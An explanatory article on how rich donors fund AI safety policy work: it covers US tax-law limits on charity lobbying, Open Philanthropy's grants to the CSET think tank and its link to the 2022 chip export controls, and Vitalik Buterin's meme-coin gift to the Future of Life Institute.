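# Large donations behind the AI safety movement's policy work

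## Who pays for AI safety policy work, and what each legal form allows

The AI safety movement consists of the organisations, researchers and donors who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For most of its history it did research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute worked largely on theory, and a small group of private donors paid for the early work. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the funders by Campos and Schiff, places the broad turn towards policy after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and politicians began to take an interest. A few donors had paid for policy work before that.

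Policy work here means writing research for officials, placing staff in government, lobbying legislators, running public campaigns and spending money on elections. None of these activities has paying customers. Trade associations fund their lobbying with dues from firms that expect to profit from the result, but the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe would be spread over everybody, and few people will pay dues for that. Campos and Schiff describe the movement as an elite-led project, in contrast to mass movements. The companies that build AI have money, but the policies would regulate them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity founded in 2014 that campaigns on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, refuses gifts from these companies and from governments. That leaves private donors, and in practice a handful of very rich ones. According to its *Finances* page, FLI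 has received more than 1,800 donations since its early days, but one man is the largest donor "by far".

### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to the Observer. Their private foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in November 2025. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until that month, researches and recommends almost all of their grants. Global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving and AI a smaller one, but Campos and Schiff count Open Philanthropy as the main grantmaker on extreme AI risk, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

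Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given money to FLI in the past. He has also sat on its board since its founding and is one of the five directors who oversee its policy positions.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is FLI's largest donor because of a single gift in 2021. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, paid for FLI's first research grants in 2015 and helped found OpenAI later that year. He has since become an AI developer, and FLI now lists his company SpaceXAI among those whose money it will not take.

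Many of these donors, and much of the staff they pay for, come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of giving that do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Tuna, who told Forbes India that she prefers to stress the ideas over the label, chooses causes by three criteria: how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether philanthropy can make progress. This approach produces fairly firm numbers for malaria, such as the cost of an added year of healthy life, but not for AI. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction cannot be studied afterwards, and that if no catastrophe happens, it is very hard to tell which grant, if any, prevented it. Grantmakers therefore rely on their own views about how AI will develop and how companies and governments will behave. Those views can differ widely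 even among people who share the method, so a large donor's personal judgement counts for more in AI policy than it would in malaria. Campos and Schiff cite critics who have called the resulting field a near-monoculture.

### Charities and foundations

The legal form a donor chooses largely determines how the money can be used. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers public charities, which draw their support from many sources, and private foundations, which draw it from few. Donors can deduct gifts to either from their taxable income. In return, neither type of organization may support or oppose a candidate for office, and both face limits on lobbying.

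Lobbying has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. In *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Chung (2025) explains that it covers attempts to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators directly or through "grassroots" appeals that urge the public to contact them. Nonpartisan research generally does not count, nor does testimony that a legislature has officially requested. The IRS (2004), the US tax authority, confirmed in an advice letter on foundations that pressing executive officials about a regulation is not lobbying either. An AI think tank could therefore spend its entire budget advising the Commerce Department on export rules for chips and do no lobbying in the legal sense.

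Public campaigns are harder to classify. The IRS generally counts a message to the public as lobbying if it takes a view on specific legislation and calls on people to act. An advertisement about the dangers of AI would become lobbying if it also asked people to call a senator about a named bill. But Chung cites a 1972 appeals court decision that treated messages about general policy positions as lobbying even though they named no bill, so a cautious charity has reason to avoid campaigns that come close to meeting the IRS's test.

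A public charity's lobbying is subject to one of two tests. By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities, a limit with no fixed percentage. Courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending, but they also consider how central it is to the organisation's purpose and how continuously it goes on. Alternatively, the charity can elect under section 501(h) to follow a formula. The rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* give the following limits for a charity that spends $10 million a year on its charitable purposes.

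| Part of yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8,500,000 | 5% | $425,000 |
| Whole $10,000,000 | 6.5% | $650,000 |

Grassroots lobbying is capped at a quarter of that sum, or $162,500. A charity that goes over pays a 25% tax on the excess. If this charity spent $850,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $50,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying, measured over four years, normally exceeded 150% of the limit, here $975,000 a year.

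Under the formula, the lobbying allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. Beyond that point, the more a charity spends, the smaller the share it can use for lobbying. For a charity the size of FLI, which spent $46.2 million in 2025, the limit would be about 2% of spending. A charity that size might be able to lobby more under the vaguer default test, but it would be less certain of the limit and would face a worse penalty, the loss of its tax exemption. Chung cites a 2012 count in which fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen the formula.

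A private foundation has no such allowance. It generally owes a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the expenditure in time. It also may not earmark a grant for lobbying, which the IRS defines as making the grant with an oral or written agreement that the recipient will use it to lobby. It can still fund a public charity's project that includes some lobbying, but under the IRS's *Specific project grants* rule, its grants for the project in a given year must not exceed the non-lobbying part of that year's budget. If the project costs $1 million that year and $200,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $800,000, and the charity has to find the rest elsewhere.

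### Groups that can lobby and campaign freely

Donors to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, generally cannot deduct their gifts. But the organisation may lobby without limit on matters related to its purpose, and lobbying may be its primary activity, according to the IRS. A 501(c)(4) with our charity's $10 million could spend all of it on lobbying, about fifteen times the $650,000 the formula allows the charity.

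Some of the $10 million could also go to elections, as long as this is not the organisation's primary activity. Nobody can say exactly how large a share is allowed, because the IRS weighs staff time and resources as well as money. It dropped an attempt to write clearer rules after 2013, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. A federal appeals court added to the uncertainty in 2024 by applying a stricter-sounding test, under which a 501(c)(4) may have no *substantial* purpose outside its exempt ones. Chung thinks the two tests may not differ much in practice.

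A 501(c)(4) does not have to give its donors' names to the IRS in its annual return or to the public. Public charities report large donors to the IRS but may remove the names from the published version of the return. Private foundations have to leave the names in.

A super PAC is a political committee that makes "independent expenditures", meaning advertising and canvassing that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with any campaign. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not cap contributions to groups that only spend in this way. A super PAC could spend all $10 million on advertisements for or against candidates for Congress, but could give none of it to the candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*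 overview cautions that the original source of the money does not always appear. If a 501(c)(4) contributes to a super PAC, for example, the public record may show only the 501(c)(4), not its donors.

Donors often combine these forms. When the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charity lobbying in 1983, it noted that a group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and collect deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3). The limit therefore restricts the use of tax-subsidised money more than it restricts donors, who can still fund lobbying through a 501(c)(4).

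A private foundation that makes a grant to a 501(c)(4) must exercise what tax law calls expenditure responsibility, which includes making all reasonable efforts to ensure that the recipient does not lobby with the grant. This makes the roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures poorly suited to paying for a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying, but the restriction does not apply to the $11 billion that Forbes India counted as Moskovitz's personal fortune.

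Much of the couple's giving also passes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at sponsoring charities. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and later recommends grants, while the sponsor legally controls the money and formally makes the grants. These accounts held $326 billion in 2023, according to Leff (2025). The sponsor is itself a 501(c)(3), so the money cannot go to candidates. The donor gains time, since the law does not require the account to pay out by any date, and privacy. For example, the Observer found that about two-thirds of the 2024 grants from the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went to one sponsor of donor-advised funds, whose public filings do not show where his money went next.

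### Endowments, renewable grants and unrestricted money

An organisation's legal form limits what it may do, but how much it depends on a donor has more to do with the timing and terms of the gift.

The recipient of a renewable grant has to satisfy the donor again every year or two. Open Philanthropy funded FLI this way. After a first grant in 2015, it made four small grants for general support, each between $100,000 and $250,000, the last in 2019. When it made the first of these four, Open Philanthropy praised FLI's past work but also published reservations about the group's plans for the coming year. Even if a funder makes no threats, staff whose salaries depend on its next decision will think about what it would like and hesitate to start a campaign that might embarrass it.

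An endowment, which is money invested to pay for an organisation's work over many years, removes the pressure to please a donor. Once the donor has given the money without conditions, he has no later funding decision with which to reward or punish the organisation. Part of Buterin's 2021 gift serves FLI as an endowment. In 2025 FLI did only limited fundraising and covered the gap between its income and its $46.2 million of spending from funds that function as an endowment.

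Few donors create endowments, however, because they require so much money at the start. An organisation that draws 5% of its fund each year needs $200 million to spend $10 million annually. An endowment also lets a board continue a poor strategy for years, because nobody outside has to approve the next budget. Whether that independence is good depends on whether one trusts the board or the donor more.

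Endowments and one-year grants can each be restricted or unrestricted. An unrestricted gift is one that the recipient may spend on any of its purposes. If a foundation gives a public charity general support and does not earmark it, the charity may use the money to lobby, within its own legal limits, and the foundation owes no tax. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* page gives an example in which the charity tells its funder that it lobbies the state legislature on mental health law, and the foundation still owes no tax. Foundations that ban lobbying in the terms of such grants are being stricter than the law requires, according to Bolder Advocacy's *Private and Public Foundations May Fund Charities that Lobby* (2018). Unrestricted grants are therefore the main way for foundation money to reach lobbyists, though the charity itself must decide to hire them.

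A funder can still have a particular use in mind when it gives "general support". Open Philanthropy described one of its $100,000 general support grants to FLI as mainly for running a call for technical research proposals. No rule required FLI to use the money that way, but an organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to keep to the plan.

### The first large gift

In 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million, which paid for what FLI calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. In the first half of that year FLI invited proposals for a first round of grants worth about $6 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, then a joint effort of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked closely with FLI as the applications came in and concluded that the good proposals needed more money than was available. In August it added $1,186,000 so that FLI could accept more of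 them, according to GiveWell's write-up *Future of Life Institute grant*.

Policy was a small part of this. The call asked for research projects by individuals and small teams, and for new centres focused on policy and forecasting. But the stated purpose was research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and such a policy centre would study government rather than lobby it. FLI could make such grants without using any of its lobbying allowance.

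## Open Philanthropy's founding grant to a Washington think tank, 2019

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University in Washington to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on national security and new technologies. CSET's main purpose was to brief officials, and its first subject was AI. The grant was about 46 times the size of the one Open Philanthropy had made to enlarge FLI's research programme. Open Philanthropy's recommendations for all causes in 2019, including global health, came to over $200 million.

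Open Philanthropy based its case for the grant heavily on Jason Matheny, the founding director. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. According to the foundation's public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it obtained references for him from leaders in defence, intelligence and policy. It also believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, the aim of effective altruism.

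Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and plans, had the most direct tie to the funder. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre before joining CSET. Most of the other founders came from government or universities. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and wrote about cybersecurity and statecraft. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, announced it that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

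Two renewals followed in 2021, both for general support. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38,920,000 over three years. With the founding grant, the three grants total $101.9 million. CSET reported the August increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the grant page, and said that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 now exceeded $100 million.

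Open Philanthropy warned in its 2019 write-up that it "would need to reconsider" its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021 and later became head of the RAND Corporation, a much larger think tank. Murdick took over at CSET, and the foundation still made the larger renewal grant after Matheny had left.

### Paying for advice before knowing what to advise

In 2019 Open Philanthropy had few firm ideas about AI policy, and it gave this as a reason to fund advisers. It argued that if AI kept improving quickly, governments would face more frequent demands to act. Officials would then make decisions on funding and regulation that could do great good or great harm, depending on details that nobody could yet foresee. Open Philanthropy thought it wise to have well-informed people near those officials before the decisions came up.

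Open Philanthropy's one substantive worry was that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make some of the risks from AI much worse. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, which argued that national security officials pay too much attention to superiority and too little to safety. A country with the best AI can still have an accident with it, or suffer from "emergent effects", harms that come from the way a whole system behaves and that nobody could find by inspecting its parts. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. It hoped that CSET would help officials take such risks seriously.

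CSET's staff reviewed the write-up before publication, so it is a friendly account, but it is fairly frank about the risks. Open Philanthropy listed two: it might be too early to give useful advice, and CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy regulation, which Open Philanthropy then thought could be premature and harmful. It went ahead under what it calls "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail because a few successes may be very large.

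Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* set out the theory more fully in late 2020. His central difficulty was "sign uncertainty", meaning that for many policy goals the foundation could not tell whether success would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by letting countries with lower safety standards take the lead.

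A risk of harm can greatly reduce a grant's expected value. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the chance of success is still 40%, but the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000.

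Muehlhauser had no concrete list of policy goals to fund because his colleagues' views were still shifting. He preferred to fund research into which goals were worth having, training for people who might work on AI policy, and better advice for governments. He put CSET in the last category. As an example of how much technology policy can achieve, he cited a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Its researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who wrote a law that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser said that his own grants might never match it.

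This reasoning has a gap because paying for advice only passes the sign uncertainty to the advisers, who will eventually recommend something. The donor has to pick them before knowing what they will say, and trust that they will choose better than the people officials would otherwise have listened to. The Nunn-Lugar researchers at least had an agreed aim, since almost everyone in Washington wanted Soviet warheads secured.

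### Staff, reports and people in government

CSET grew quickly on the founding grant. By the 2021 renewal it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Murdick credited the form of the funding, which let researchers choose important topics without having to deliver a series of short-term products to the donor. Reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had cited CSET's work. Matheny sat on the commission, however, and a citation shows only that someone found a report useful.

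CSET's staff also testify regularly. In 2022, according to CSET, research fellow Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2023, Murdick spoke to a Senate panel about the long-term risks of AI. Senior fellow Lohn (2026) told the US-China commission that Beijing treats hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology, alongside buying data and intercepting it in transit.

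CSET's third product was staff trained for government jobs, which had been one of its stated goals from the start. By 2021, former employees were working at the National Security Council, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced one such move through records the Examiner obtained under freedom of information law. Matheny, by then in the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

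It is harder to say how much all this changed policy. Murdick wrote in 2022 that "a few policy analysts at CSET" had contributed to the shift in thinking behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the law that subsidises American chip production. The claim is modest, but it comes from CSET's own director. The export controls of the same year are better documented, because outside reporters have reconstructed how officials made them.

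### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. The strategy depended on the fact that training a leading AI system takes large numbers of advanced chips, which China could not make without foreign machines.

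Open Philanthropy's 2019 write-up does not mention chips or export controls, but by 2020 CSET researcher Saif Khan had published an analysis of semiconductor supply chains, which Muehlhauser listed among the work he had found helpful. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) discussed the security benefits of China's chip dependence among the aims of US policy. Khan, Buchanan and their colleague Tarun Chhabra also co-wrote reports urging the US and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking tools to China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

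All three men then joined the Biden administration, as did Matheny. As early as the presidential transition, they and others were told to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan and extended it to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the plan who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. In August officials told the chipmaker Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. The full rule followed in October, four months after Matheny left the White House.

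So there is good evidence that people from CSET recommended controls of this kind and then helped to write them. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET, because senior officials had published the same views while they worked there. That shows that the officials kept their opinions when they changed jobs, but not that CSET, still less Open Philanthropy, told them what to do once they were in government.

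The controls might have appeared even without CSET. The first Trump administration had already put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In 2020 it used the "foreign direct product rule", which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop a Taiwanese chipmaker from supplying Huawei. It had also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of advanced chipmaking machines. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra dates the first shot to that administration's actions against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The NZ Herald describes separate pressure from intelligence reports that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop hypersonic weapons and to attack encrypted US government messages.

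The National Security Commission on AI also recommended export controls in 2021, and Chris McGuire, who led research there, later joined the White House effort too. McGuire told The Wire China that analysts had spotted a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that the legal tools to exploit it existed. Gregory Allen of CSIS called CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the question. Matheny's seat on the commission linked the two, but the commission was a public body with its own staff.

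CSET probably affected the design and timing of the controls more than the decision to confront China. A president who told his staff to "go for the jugular" would probably have restricted Chinese technology somehow. But the grant had paid for several people to spend up to two years working out which chips and machines mattered, and they were available when he took office. This is an inference, and Matheny, who had held senior intelligence posts before CSET existed, could have returned to government without it.

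If CSET did have this effect, it is awkward for the reasoning behind the grant. Three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible". This is close to the attitude that Danzig had warned about and that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would temper. A supporter could answer that a large lead gives American developers time to be careful, but it may also speed up the race if China regards it as a threat. Muehlhauser had said that he usually remained somewhat unsure whether even the work he found most helpful would do more good than harm. Effective altruists were also unsure about the rule after it came out. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on their forum, summarised the new policy and listed open questions about its effect on catastrophic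 risks.

The later evidence is mixed too. The CSET analyst Hanna Dohmen said in November 2025 that China still lagged well behind in making chips because of American and allied controls on equipment. Gina Raimondo, whose department issued the 2022 rule, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". In August 2025 the second Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips to China, in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

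### Whether one donor set the agenda

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described CSET as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy and as part of a larger network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the foundation was "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". He feared that Congress would focus on speculative catastrophes and neglect the harms of existing AI, without knowing who had paid for the advice.

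CSET's spokeswoman, Tessa Baker, replied that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CSET's *Funding Policy* says that the research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and staff ideas, and that the centre neither lobbies nor advocates for policies, though its publications may assess which actions would promote security. The difference between such assessments and advocacy is small for an organisation whose researchers called for export controls. Still, the 2021 grants were for general support.

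CSET had other funders from early on, but they gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page records a two-year, $2 million grant made in November 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, which Buchanan later directed. That was about $1 million a year, compared with an average of $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy's founding grant.

The subjects CSET studies are some evidence against the charge that Open Philanthropy controls it. The critics in Politico thought Open Philanthropy's network was obsessed with human extinction, whereas Jacobin accused CSET of being too hawkish on China. Much of CSET's published work is on subjects such as Chinese military purchasing and the supply of cybersecurity workers, which a donor who wanted to frighten Congress about rogue AI would be unlikely to choose. But a donor that chooses a centre's founder partly because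 he shares its outlook may not need to direct the research afterwards. Baker's reply addresses interference in the centre's work, but the stronger criticism is about the choice of founder.

Critics also allege a financial motive, because Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021 and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, named Moskovitz in letters to federal agencies, in which he argued that staff borrowed under the personnel law might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. The investment is unlikely to explain CSET's view on chips, since Khan had published his analysis before Moskovitz invested. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper criticised the arrangement but conceded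 that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### CSET's funding now

CSET has since become less visibly dependent on Open Philanthropy's money. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists that year's donors, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The two largest donors, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, each gave $1 million or more. Hewlett, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two other foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, the defence contractor Leidos and Danzig, whose report had helped to justify the founding grant, gave smaller sums.

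These gifts add up to at least $2.4 million, but the top band has no ceiling, so the total could be much higher. The list does not prove that CSET has stopped using Open Philanthropy's money, because the earlier grants were meant to last until 2025. CSET's general donor list, which gives no dates, still names only Open Philanthropy in the band above $10 million.

Having more donors addresses the complaint about a single funder, but some of them are companies with a commercial interest in the subjects CSET studies. Nvidia, which lost sales under the chip controls, gave between $1,000 and $15,000 in 2025, too little to buy much influence. Google.org's gift is large enough to matter more. People now also move from government to CSET as well as from CSET to government. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department when the October 2022 rule came out, joined CSET's new advisory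 board in October 2025. Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, became interim executive director in September 2025.

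## The 2021 Shiba Inu gift and how it became an endowment

Open Philanthropy studied its grant to CSET closely before making it, and could refuse to renew it. In 2021 FLI received a gift more than six times as large as the three CSET grants combined. The donor had never asked for the assets he gave away, and he did not expect them to sell for much.

### Half of a joke currency

Shiba Inu is a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that people buy largely because of jokes and excitement online. Its creator, known only by the alias Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and gave half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin. According to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021), Ryoshi wrote that there was "no greatness without vulnerability" and that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. The gift linked the coin to a famous name and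 kept half the supply off the market, but it also meant that Buterin could crash the price by selling.

By the spring of 2021 Buterin's coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* summarises the account he gave in March 2026 of what he did next. He thought the bubble would soon burst, so he hurried to swap some of the coins for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and donated the proceeds to several causes. He then gave half of his remaining coins to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund, and the other half to FLI. The summary omits that in May 2021 Buterin also destroyed most of his holding by sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it. The two charities shared what was left.

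Buterin gave to the Indian fund first. On 12 May he said that he had sent it more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other meme coins, together worth an estimated $1.2 billion. The Shiba Inu coins were a tenth of those available. Shiba Inu's price fell by 33%, which cut the currency's total value by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. Two of the other donated coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44% and 57%. Many holders had assumed that Buterin would never part with his coins, and the charity now had reason to sell them to pay for hospital supplies.

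The Future of Life Institute (FLI) persuaded Vitalik Buterin to donate with a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks. He later objected to the political work it did with the money.

### Why the coins were worth less than their price

A coin's quoted price is the price of the latest trade, which may have been very small. Someone selling a large holding uses up the best offers first and must then accept lower ones. Multiplying the quoted price by the number of coins therefore overstates what the holding would raise, and the error grows with the holding's size relative to the market.

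Many meme coins trade in automated pools, where the effect follows from a simple formula. A pool holds some ether and some coins, and it sets its price so that the amount of one multiplied by the amount of the other stays constant. Suppose that a pool holds $10 million of ether and 1 trillion coins, so that the quoted price is $10 per million coins. If a seller adds *n* trillion coins, the ether left in the pool falls to 10/(1 + *n*) million dollars, and the seller receives the difference:

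10 − 10/(1 + *n*) = 10*n*/(1 + *n*) million dollars

A seller with 1 trillion coins, worth $10 million at the quoted price, would receive $5 million, and a seller with 50 trillion, worth $500 million, would receive $9.8 million. No seller could take out more than the $10 million of ether in the pool, however many coins he sold.

In real markets, a large sale lowers the price less because coins trade in several places and new buyers appear when the price drops, which is a reason to sell slowly. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion coins and that the Indian fund should sell gradually.

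Buterin expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for its share, but by his account it got about $500 million. The buyers already in the market could hardly have supplied that much, so new ones must have kept arriving for longer than he thought likely. He believed he was giving FLI something on the scale of Musk's $10 million in 2015, and did not set out to make it one of the richest organisations in the field.

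### From $665.9 million to $11.6 million

Charities record donated assets at their market value on arrival. FLI's 2021 tax return, as summarised in Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, lists non-cash gifts of $665,882,523, almost fifty times the total contributions FLI had reported from 2014 to 2020. The gift total is evidently the source of the $665.8 million usually given as the size of Buterin's donation, although the summary names no donor and the total could include small gifts from other people. The amount is plausible for an equal split with the Indian fund, since a tenth of the available coins would have been worth about $760 million after the first fall in price.

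Two years later, almost none of this money was on FLI's books. The 2021 figures below come from Intellispect and from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, part of its database of tax returns. The 2022 figures come from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*.

| Change in FLI's net assets | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2021 | 2.4 |
| Non-cash gifts | +665.9 |
| Other contributions and investment income | +7.2 |
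| Losses on the sale of assets | −123.6 |
| Spending, including grants | −16.1 |
| Other changes | +1.2 |
| **Net assets at the end of 2021** | **537.1** |
| Contributions and investment income in 2022 | +4.4 |
| Investment losses | −150.8 |
| Grants to charities | −372.7 |
| Other spending | −6.3 |
| **Net assets at the end of 2022** | **11.6** |

The loss of $123.6 million in 2021 is mostly, and perhaps entirely, the gap between the recorded value of the coins and what FLI got for them. If FLI sold them all that year and had no other losses, the sales raised about $542 million. But FLI also held $123.9 million of "other assets" at the end of the year, which could include unsold coins. If those assets were all unsold coins, the sales raised only about $418 million. Buterin's figure of $500 million falls between the two, so his account and the tax return are compatible.

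In 2022, a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrencies, FLI lost a further $150.8 million, or 28% of what it had held in January. Its 2022 tax return shows a loss of $90.0 million because it counts only losses on assets that FLI sold. The financial statement also counts a fall of about $60.8 million in the value of assets that FLI still held.

The two years' losses totaled $274.4 million, or 41% of the value FLI had recorded for the gift. About $390 million is therefore a better guide than $665.8 million to how much money the donation gave FLI. That is still nearly four times as much as CSET received from Open Philanthropy.

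### Where the 2022 grants went

FLI gave away $372.7 million in 2022, far more than in any other year. The largest recipient on record is the Lightcone Foundation. Money also went to the two recipients named in some accounts of the gift, a donor-advised fund and FLI's sister charity, the Future of Life Foundation.

Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database for grant-seekers, lists a grant of $162,587,667 to establish Lightcone as a related organisation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which must be wrong, because Lightcone's 2022 tax return, published in the Siviq database, shows the same amount, to the dollar, as income from related organisations. Kindora also lists $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation, and according to Cause IQ the foundation reported exactly that sum in contributions for 2022.

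The donor-advised fund is harder to trace. According to its return, Lightcone set one up in 2022 with $10 million at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds. FLI had given the same sponsor $10 million in 2021 "in support of FLI's mission", probably for a similar account. Both sums are much smaller than the grant to Lightcone, and neither was part of FLI's own 2022 grants.

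Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation account for $187.6 million, about half of the $372.7 million. The other grants in Kindora's list that could date from 2022 add up to about $13 million. That leaves at least $170 million with no recipient in the list. A donor-advised fund may have received it, as the secondary accounts suggest, or Kindora, which got the dates wrong, may have failed to copy part of the return.

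### An endowment outside FLI's own accounts

Lightcone is a charity registered in Nevada. It had no employees in 2022, and its stated purpose is to support the mission of the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants. All four of its directors also sat on FLI's board: Max Tegmark (FLI's president), Anthony Aguirre (now its executive director), Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone classed only one of the four as independent, and it reported in its return that the president and the treasurer have a family relationship.

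FLI's grant included $112.6 million in publicly traded securities. At the end of 2022, Lightcone held $147.7 million, mostly in such securities, with $11.6 million in closely held companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds.

Some of the money has since returned to FLI. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. Its dates are wrong again, but FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments in exactly those amounts for 2023 and 2024. FLI's *Financial Statements* report that Lightcone gave $45.2 million in 2025 and that a single donor supplied 99% of that year's income.

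FLI can therefore still pay salaries every year with money that has left its balance sheet. Its directors do not need to persuade an outside funder, because four of them also run the body that holds the reserve. FLI itself can operate with little money of its own. It ended 2025 with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending.

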